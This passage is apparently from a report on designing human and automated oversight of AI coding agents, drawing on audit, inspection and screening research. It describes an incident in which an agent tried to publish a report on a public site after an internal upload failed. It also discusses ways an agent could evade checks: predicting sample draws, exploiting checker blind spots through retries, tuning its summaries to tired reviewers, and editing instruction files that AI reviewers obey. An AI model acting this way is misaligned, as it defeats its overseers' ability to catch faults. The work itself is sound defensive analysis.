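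The office recommended giving the schedule only to monitoring agencies and their laboratories, and regularly comparing the monitors' readings with other measurements. The EPA agreed. But hiding a fixed schedule works less well than choosing the days at random, since anyone who watches a monitor that runs every third day can soon work out the pattern.

The agencies that still receive the schedule may also have an interest in the results. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, by Mu, Rubin and Zou, tested whether monitors stopped recording when local governments were forecasting bad air. One monitor in Jersey City recorded 33% less often on days with pollution alerts. Among more than 1,300 monitors, the study found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

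An agent that kept its own logs, or compiled the list from which reviewers drew their sample, would have a similar opportunity to avoid checks. The overseer should therefore draw the sample from a complete list that comes from a source other than the agent, and only after the work is final. If the agent can predict the draw, it can plan around the checks as it could with a fixed schedule.

### Testing unpredictability in fish markets

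Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, tested unpredictable inspections. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular and overfished species, every September while the fish reproduce. In September 2015, the national fisheries agency sent inspectors to outdoor markets to fine vendors who broke the ban. The fine was $200, about two weeks' earnings for an average vendor.

The researchers randomly assigned 39 groups of vendors to inspections on a predictable schedule, such as the same mornings every week, and another 44 to inspections on days that kept changing, without changing the number of visits per week. To measure illegal sales, surveyors posed as shoppers and tried to buy hake. Compared with markets that the agency left alone, the share of stalls selling hake fell by 6.0 percentage points under the predictable schedule and 19.2 points under the unpredictable one. A difference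 this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.036).

This is the strongest field evidence here for unpredictability itself, because the researchers varied it at random. Unpredictable inspections were also more expensive, since inspectors had to be on call for longer. More frequent visits did not clearly help. Sales fell by 7.0 points with frequent inspections and 16.2 points with less frequent ones, although that difference could easily be chance. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that vendors learned the weaknesses of the inspections faster when visits were frequent.

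In the theoretical model, a vendor sells openly only if the chance of an inspection is no higher than the profit divided by the fine. If the agency can't reach that level in every market, random visits spread evenly across markets may deter nobody in the long run, and the agency can do better by concentrating on some of them.

The overseer with 1,000 outputs has time to check only 50, or 5%. If deterring violations takes a check rate of 10%, spreading the checks across all outputs won't deter them. Using all 50 checks on the 500 most important outputs would reach 10% for those, but leave the other half unchecked. The overseer may therefore have to choose between deterring violations in sensitive work and estimating the fault rate across all outputs. A stronger penalty could avoid that choice, because with a loss of 19 instead of 9, a 5% check rate would be enough.

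### Audits by lottery

Since 2003, Brazil's federal audit agency has chosen municipalities for audit in public draws, using the same machinery as a popular money lottery and broadcasting the results on television. A second random selection determines which local projects the auditors examine. If they see clear evidence of corruption in another project, they must ask the central office before investigating it. A mayor therefore can't steer the auditors towards a well-run school by making a good impression.

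Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, designed an experiment with the agency to test whether a higher risk of audit changes behaviour. In May 2009, the agency told the mayors of 120 randomly chosen municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. Each of the 120 therefore had a 25% risk of audit, compared with about 5% for other municipalities.

The higher risk of an audit reduced the share of public purchases with evidence of corruption by about 15 percentage points, even though three-quarters of the mayors would never face one. However, Zamboni and Litschig could not rule out that some officials had moved their corruption to money that federal auditors don't examine, or had waited until the risk fell again.

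*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) examines how audits affected later corruption. By February 2015, the lotteries had produced 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so the agency had audited some places more than once. Because the draws were random, the researchers could compare municipalities receiving their first audit with those audited before. Corruption was about 8% lower in those audited before.

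All the municipalities faced the same risk in the next draw, so a mayor who knew the odds would have had little reason to react to the last draw. Avis and colleagues think that mayors were unsure how likely future audits were, and raised their estimates after experiencing one. Mayors also seem to have learned from their neighbours. In places with local media, an additional audit nearby reduced corruption by about 7.5%.

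The threat of punishment seems to have mattered most. An audit made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, about 20% more likely. In a model fitted to the data, the expected legal consequences of corruption explained 72% of the reduction.

An AI agent may not learn in this way. If it starts each task with no memory of earlier ones, it can't raise its estimate of the risk after a check, and it won't hear about checks on other agents. Overseers would have to teach it about the checks through training or describe them in its instructions, and then test whether its behaviour changed.

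### Opening the right output and missing the fault

A lottery prevents an agent's record or reassurances from affecting which outputs people check. It doesn't improve how well people read those outputs, since a label such as "routine tidying" can still mislead someone reviewing a randomly selected change.

An experiment on Indonesian road-building shows how much can go wrong even when a check is certain. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 villages that were about to build roads with government money. Auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, some villages, chosen at random, were told that auditors would definitely check their project and report the results at a public meeting.

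To measure theft independently, engineers dug ten small holes at random places in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the road contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked villagers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with the village's reported spending. The gap was 27.7% in villages that faced only the usual risk of an audit, and 19.2% in villages that knew one was coming.

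The certainty of an audit therefore cut the missing money by nearly a third, but about a fifth of the spending was still unaccounted for. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were procedural problems that rarely proved theft. For instance, half of the villages had not kept their daily spending ledgers correctly, and 38% had not followed the rules for buying materials.

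Some misconduct also moved to places the auditors didn't look. The auditors examined accounts and construction but not who got the jobs, and projects in the audited villages hired more relatives of the officials in charge. In Chile, some fish vendors adapted to inspections by keeping their hake in a cooler behind the price board, and others put fresh hake on ice and said they had caught it before the ban. When the researchers counted hidden and supposedly frozen fish as well as openly displayed fish, the overall effect of inspections shrank from 17.8 points to 13.0 and was no longer statistically significant.

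Checks work better when the evidence is hard to dispute. The higher audit risk in Zamboni and Litschig's experiment reduced corruption in purchasing, where officials have to document every step, but it did not measurably improve health services. If patients said a clinic had been closed during opening hours, the staff could deny it, and the auditors had no way to tell who was right. Health workers also risked at most their jobs, while purchasing officials could go to prison.

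The inspection game can include this problem. If a reviewer recognises a violation in an opened output with probability *d*, the check rate needed to remove the incentive rises from 10% to

10% / *d*.

To catch 10% of all violations, a reviewer who catches half of the violations they open would have to check 20% of outputs. A reviewer who catches 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers blocked in Anthropic's permission study, would have to check about 74%. One who catches less than 10% would fall short even if they checked everything.

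Poor reading lowers the chance of finding faults in the same way. Fifty random checks have a 64% chance of finding at least one of the 20 faults if the reviewer recognises every fault they see. If they recognise only 13.6% of those faults, the chance falls to about 13%. That reviewer would gain more from reading each output with fewer assumptions than from checking more outputs.

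## Keeping the reviewer's judgement independent of the system's account

Even a developer who opens a randomly chosen code change usually sees the agent's title and summary first. If these describe the change as routine tidying, the developer may read the code that way and overlook a missing security check. Several designs try to stop the agent's account from influencing how people read its work, and some also affect which outputs people open.

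### Planted errors

A planted error is a known fault that someone adds to the material under review to find out whether reviewers catch it. Many airports do this with threat image projection. Software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. A security officer who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns immediately whether it was a planted image. If it was, the officer examines the X-ray again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. The software records how many planted items each officer catches, and EU rules require extra training for officers who score too low.

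*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted items shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. It compared the officers' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which the airport sent people through security with prohibited items. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item in a covert test. However, officers found only 79% of the covert items, which was lower than their detection rate for planted items. The scores are therefore useful for comparing officers, but they overstate how many real threats the officers would catch.

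Some planted images also look fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that 51 officers rated 600 of them and judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. An officer could learn to look for such flaws instead of weapons. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a later experiment with 83 officers, in which planted items were easier to spot when they lined up badly with the rest of the bag. But the paper estimates that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

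Planting errors can also make people better at finding real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes experiments in which students searched for a rare T or O among similar shapes. In one experiment, planted targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without increasing false alarms. In another, students who saw planted targets of only one letter got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking suggested that planted targets drew people's eyes first to shapes that resembled those targets, but did not make them inspect more of the display. A team that plants only simple coding bugs might therefore train its reviewers to find simple bugs, but leave them just as likely to miss a deleted login check.

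Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in agents' output. They don't test the idea, but a team reviewing code could do it as follows:

1. The team collects real faults that it has found in earlier work.
2. A person or program separate from the agent adds one of these faults to a copy of a new change and leaves the agent's title and summary as they are.
3. The reviewer decides whether to approve the copy, without knowing whether it contains a planted fault.
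4. The software reveals the fault and stops the altered copy from reaching the product.
5. The reviewer examines the original change.

Airport officers see every bag, so planting test items in bags checks only how well the officers inspect what they see. A software team can also test how well reviewers choose what to inspect, by planting faults in changes they may never open. Suppose the team plants one fault in each of 20 changes labelled "routine", and reviewers open three of these changes and catch two of the faults. They missed 17 faults because they didn't open the changes and only one because they overlooked it, so telling them to read more carefully would not help much.

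Planted errors also give a rough estimate of how many real faults reviewers miss. If they catch 12 of 20 planted faults, or 60%, and find 9 real ones in the same changes, there were probably about

9 / 0.6 = 15

real faults, of which they missed six. This assumes that real faults are as easy to spot as planted ones, which wasn't true at the airport. With only 20 planted faults, the reviewers' true catch rate could also easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%, which would mean between 11 and 23 real faults.

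The method takes up reviewers' time, and someone has to keep replacing the planted faults so that people don't learn to recognise them. It can also give false reassurance. Buser and colleagues warn that once officers learn that a bag contains no planted item, they may wrongly assume it is safe. Similarly, a developer who has just caught a planted fault might only glance at the original change. Mitchell and colleagues add that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data to judge staff. They suggest that missed errors should instead lead to a break, a change of task or more training.

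Another of their proposals, which bears more directly on expectation management, is to track whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers show signs of tiring. If it does, the agent might be adapting to weaker oversight. But reviewers may also get different kinds of work later in the day, so the team would need to compare similar tasks.

### Recording a judgement first

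A reviewer can form an independent expectation by writing down a prediction or judgement before seeing the system's account. For example, a developer could use the original request to note which files should change, roughly how long the change should be, and what could go wrong. They would then read the code and record a verdict before opening the agent's summary. If the summary changed their mind, they would have to point to something in the code or the test results that justified the new verdict.

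Having reviewers write down a prediction before they read the agent's account is close to what Kinney and Uecker recommended for auditors. It also lets a team check later how often a reviewer abandoned a correct first judgement after reading the account.

Researchers have tested related measures, called "cognitive forcing", which are meant to stop people from quickly accepting an AI system's advice, for instance by withholding the advice until the user has made a decision. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most.

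Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias from an AI system's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy thinking hard. Employers therefore can't assume it will help the reviewers who most need it. The paper also cites five studies, totalling 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A reviewer who must effectively redo an agent's work to check it may accept the agent's answer however good the explanation is.

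The order in which people read things matters too. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four products from Amazon. For each product, participants read the description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, with either the summary or the reviews first. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. Each summary had a positive and a negative version.

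On average, the summary moved people's attitude to the product by about 0.9 points when they read it before the reviews, but only 0.4 when they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. This supports reading the code before the summary. It also suggests that people can recover from a misleading summary if they then read the underlying material. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries and often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

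However, most of the effect of order came from negative summaries. The study's statistical model implies that a positive summary moved attitudes by only about 0.3 points when it came first and 0.15 when it came second. Reassuring summaries are the main concern in code review, so hiding them might help less than the average suggests. But the participants had only four short reviews to read, and a developer facing 600 lines of code may never read far enough to correct a first impression.

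People often dislike these safeguards. Buçinca and colleagues found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the measures that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating, complex or cumbersome. That gives companies a commercial reason to leave them out. The safeguards also take time. If a prediction takes five minutes, a developer who reads ten changes a day will spend 50 minutes on predictions. After a few weeks, they might start writing the same vague prediction for every change.

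If a developer has already used the agent's summaries to choose which changes to review, it is too late for a prediction to keep the summaries from influencing that choice. A team could instead ask for brief predictions about a whole batch before anyone sees the summaries. Suppose the request is to correct spelling on the help pages, and the developer predicts that only help-page files will change. If the agent has also edited a login file, software can flag that change for review, however it is labelled. This method still relies on surprise, but the agent has no part in setting the developer's expectations. It could still miss a fault in a file that the developer expected to change.

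### A second reviewer who doesn't see the summary

If the first reviewer needs the agent's summary to work quickly, a team can give a second reviewer the original request, the code and the test results, but not the agent's title, its summary or the first reviewer's verdict. The two reviewers record their findings separately, and a third person settles any disagreement. The agent's code comments are also part of its account, so a strict version would hide those at first too.

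The benefit of a second reader depends on whether the two miss the same things. Suppose each catches 60% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss a fault 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. But suppose half the faults are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each still catches 60% overall, but together they miss

(0.1² + 0.7²) / 2 = 25%.

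A shared summary could add to this overlap, because both reviewers would start with the same assumption. Hiding the summary from one of them removes that cause, but it doesn't make hard faults easier to see.

Research on searching for rare targets shows that a second reader sometimes adds little. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study in which having two people search together did not improve detection. Other studies conflict with this result, and people who search together can influence each other, unlike readers who work blind.

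Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested a closer equivalent with volunteers who looked for targets in simulated scans. In one arrangement, two people read every image independently and a third settled disagreements, as in Australian breast screening. In the other, one person read each image and spent the time saved on extra images with planted targets. The extra images raised the share containing a target from 4% to 44%.

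Neither arrangement clearly made people better at telling targets from harmless shapes. In the more realistic of the two experiments, planted targets led people to find more real targets but also raise more false alarms. Each experiment had only 14 first readers, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Still, a team with a fixed amount of review time shouldn't assume that either method is the better use of it.

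Neither study tested what happens when a second reviewer works without an AI agent's summary. The case for withholding the summary rests mainly on evidence that people's judgements move towards an account they have already seen. But an accurate summary helps people understand unfamiliar code, so a second reviewer without one will probably read more slowly and question some changes that are fine.

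A second reading roughly doubles the work of reviewing an output, so it makes most sense for work such as login or payment code. It doesn't help with changes that nobody opens. If the first reviewer decides which changes get a second reading, a reassuring summary can prevent both readings, so the team should choose those changes by the files involved or at random.

### Comparing reports with action logs

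An action log records the commands an agent ran, the files it changed and the services it contacted. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's summary with this log to find where the two differ.

Software should compare the agent's report with the log in both directions. It first splits the report into separate claims and looks for a log entry that supports each one. If the agent reports that all the tests passed but the log shows that it skipped 28 of 240, the claim fails. The software then lists important actions in the log that the report leaves out, such as a change to user permissions. A person looks at the mismatches.

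Software can make this comparison for every output, so the comparison can affect which outputs reviewers select as well as how they read them. It can flag a false report that looks ordinary. Zhang and colleagues relied on a similar comparison in their tests of everyday computing tasks, which suggests the method is practical.

The log has to come from software that the agent can't alter. It also has to be complete, which is hard because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, the information about an agent's work is dense and spread across many components, some of which change or disappear. Automatic matching also makes mistakes, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues' number-tracing program did, and a reviewer who gets too many false alarms may start ignoring them.

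Even a perfect match can't show whether "routine" was a fair word for a change. The team can reduce this problem by setting its own rules for labels, such as never counting a change that touches the login system as routine. A log of passing tests also doesn't show whether the tests were any good, which matters most when the agent wrote them.

### Automatic checks on every action

An automated checker can examine everything an agent does without getting tired. The one in Claude Code blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. If the agent can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

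In an incident at Anthropic's own offices, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed, and the checker stopped it. In the company's permission study, the checker blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands, while human testers blocked 13.6%. When the danger is visible in the command itself, as in these cases, automated checking has a clear advantage over repeated requests for approval.

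Anthropic also had an outside company, Apollo Research, look for weaknesses by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the checker more information about the project it was protecting, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved checker caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The attacks were more malicious than the agent's normal behaviour, so Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

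A checker's misses may also follow a pattern. A tired person might overlook a dangerous command at 4 p.m. and catch the same one the next morning, but an automated checker may allow it every time. A system that learned these blind spots could exploit them, as the managers did in Bowlin's auditing game.

Retries could have a similar effect without any learning. Suppose a checker has a 7% chance of missing each attempt at a harmful action, and an agent makes up to three different attempts. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%. A limit on consecutive blocks is therefore useful even if each check is fairly accurate.

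### What AI reviewers miss

Automated checking is harder when identifying a fault requires judgement. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied changes to agent instruction files. These text files contain instructions for agents working on a project, including which commands to run and which files to leave alone. A bad line can affect everything an agent does on the project, but ordinary software tests cannot show whether an instruction is sensible or out of date.

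The researchers collected 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised about 446 sets of changes and had people check that the concerns were well founded. They then ran three AI reviewers on the same changes, with access to the whole project. OpenCode raised 3.9% of the human concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. All three together raised only 6.9%.

These figures don't mean that AI reviewers miss 96% of faults in general. A concern counted as caught only if two human judges could find a passage in the AI review that made the same point. About a third of the concerns were about something missing from a file, and reviewers can reasonably disagree about what a file should include. The study also used models that were no longer the newest when it appeared in November 2026. The paper cites tests on ordinary code in which single AI tools found 20% to 77% of the problems, depending on the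 test.

Most of the concerns that all three AI reviewers missed seem to have mattered. Where the outcome was known, the people who wrote the changes acted on 71% of them, compared with 55% of the concerns that at least one AI reviewer raised. The AI reviewers did best on points they could check against facts, such as a broken command or an outdated version number, and worst on whether an instruction was worth having.

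Some of the failures happened because the AI reviewers relied on the account they were reviewing. They received each change's title and description along with the files. They also loaded the instruction file under review as part of their own instructions, and in several cases obeyed it. In another case, OpenCode praised a file for describing the folder structure correctly, although the file referred to a folder that didn't exist.

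An agent that can edit such a file might therefore influence the software that checks its work, intentionally or not. It would be safer to give the checker the instructions from before the change, have it treat the new version only as text to examine, and hide the agent's description until the checker has reported its findings. Using a model from another company might reduce shared blind spots. In this study, the three reviewers mostly caught different concerns but together still missed 93%.

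AI reviews can also become another reassuring account that people rely on. Yang and colleagues found that nearly 40% of AI comments on real changes to instruction files described the change without judging it. A developer who sees a tidy file-by-file description under the heading "review" might assume that the AI has already checked the work.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Selection | Reading | Does it depend on surprise? |
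|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Measures it if some faults are in outputs that reviewers might skip | Measures it, and may improve it for similar faults | No, if the planted faults include ordinary-looking ones |
| Judgement recorded first | Protects it only if reviewers make predictions before choosing what to open | Reduces the influence of the agent's account | Partly, but the reviewer sets the expectation |
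| Blind second review | No protection unless the choice of outputs is also independent | Protects one reader from the summary, but not from faults that are hard to see | No |
| Comparing reports with logs | Flags any output whose report doesn't match the record | Exposes false claims and omissions, but not misleading labels | No |
| Automated checking | Covers every action | Does the first reading itself, with its own blind spots | Not on the overseer's, but it may miss harm that looks normal |

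Mitchell and colleagues recommend using several methods together, and these designs can be combined. Software can check every action and compare every report with the log, which leaves people more time for predictions and for blind review of sensitive work. Planted errors can then show whether the other methods are working.

The team can also use the altered changes to test whether an agent's wording makes reviewers less careful, by describing some of them plainly and others reassuringly.

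### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law requires human oversight of some AI systems but leaves most of these choices open. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the law classes as high-risk, such as those employers use to select job applicants. As Gaube and colleagues explain, it requires human oversight to reduce the risks that technical safeguards can't remove. Overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and override or disregard it. They must also stay alert to automation bias. Many coding agents probably fall outside the high-risk category.

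The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The date for a particular system depends on the proposal's outcome.

Watching for anomalies is a form of surprise-triggered review, so an overseer could do it conscientiously and still miss harmful outputs that look normal. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, judging by the experiments on auditors. Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. These people check the match independently of each other, but they may all have already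 seen the system's answer.
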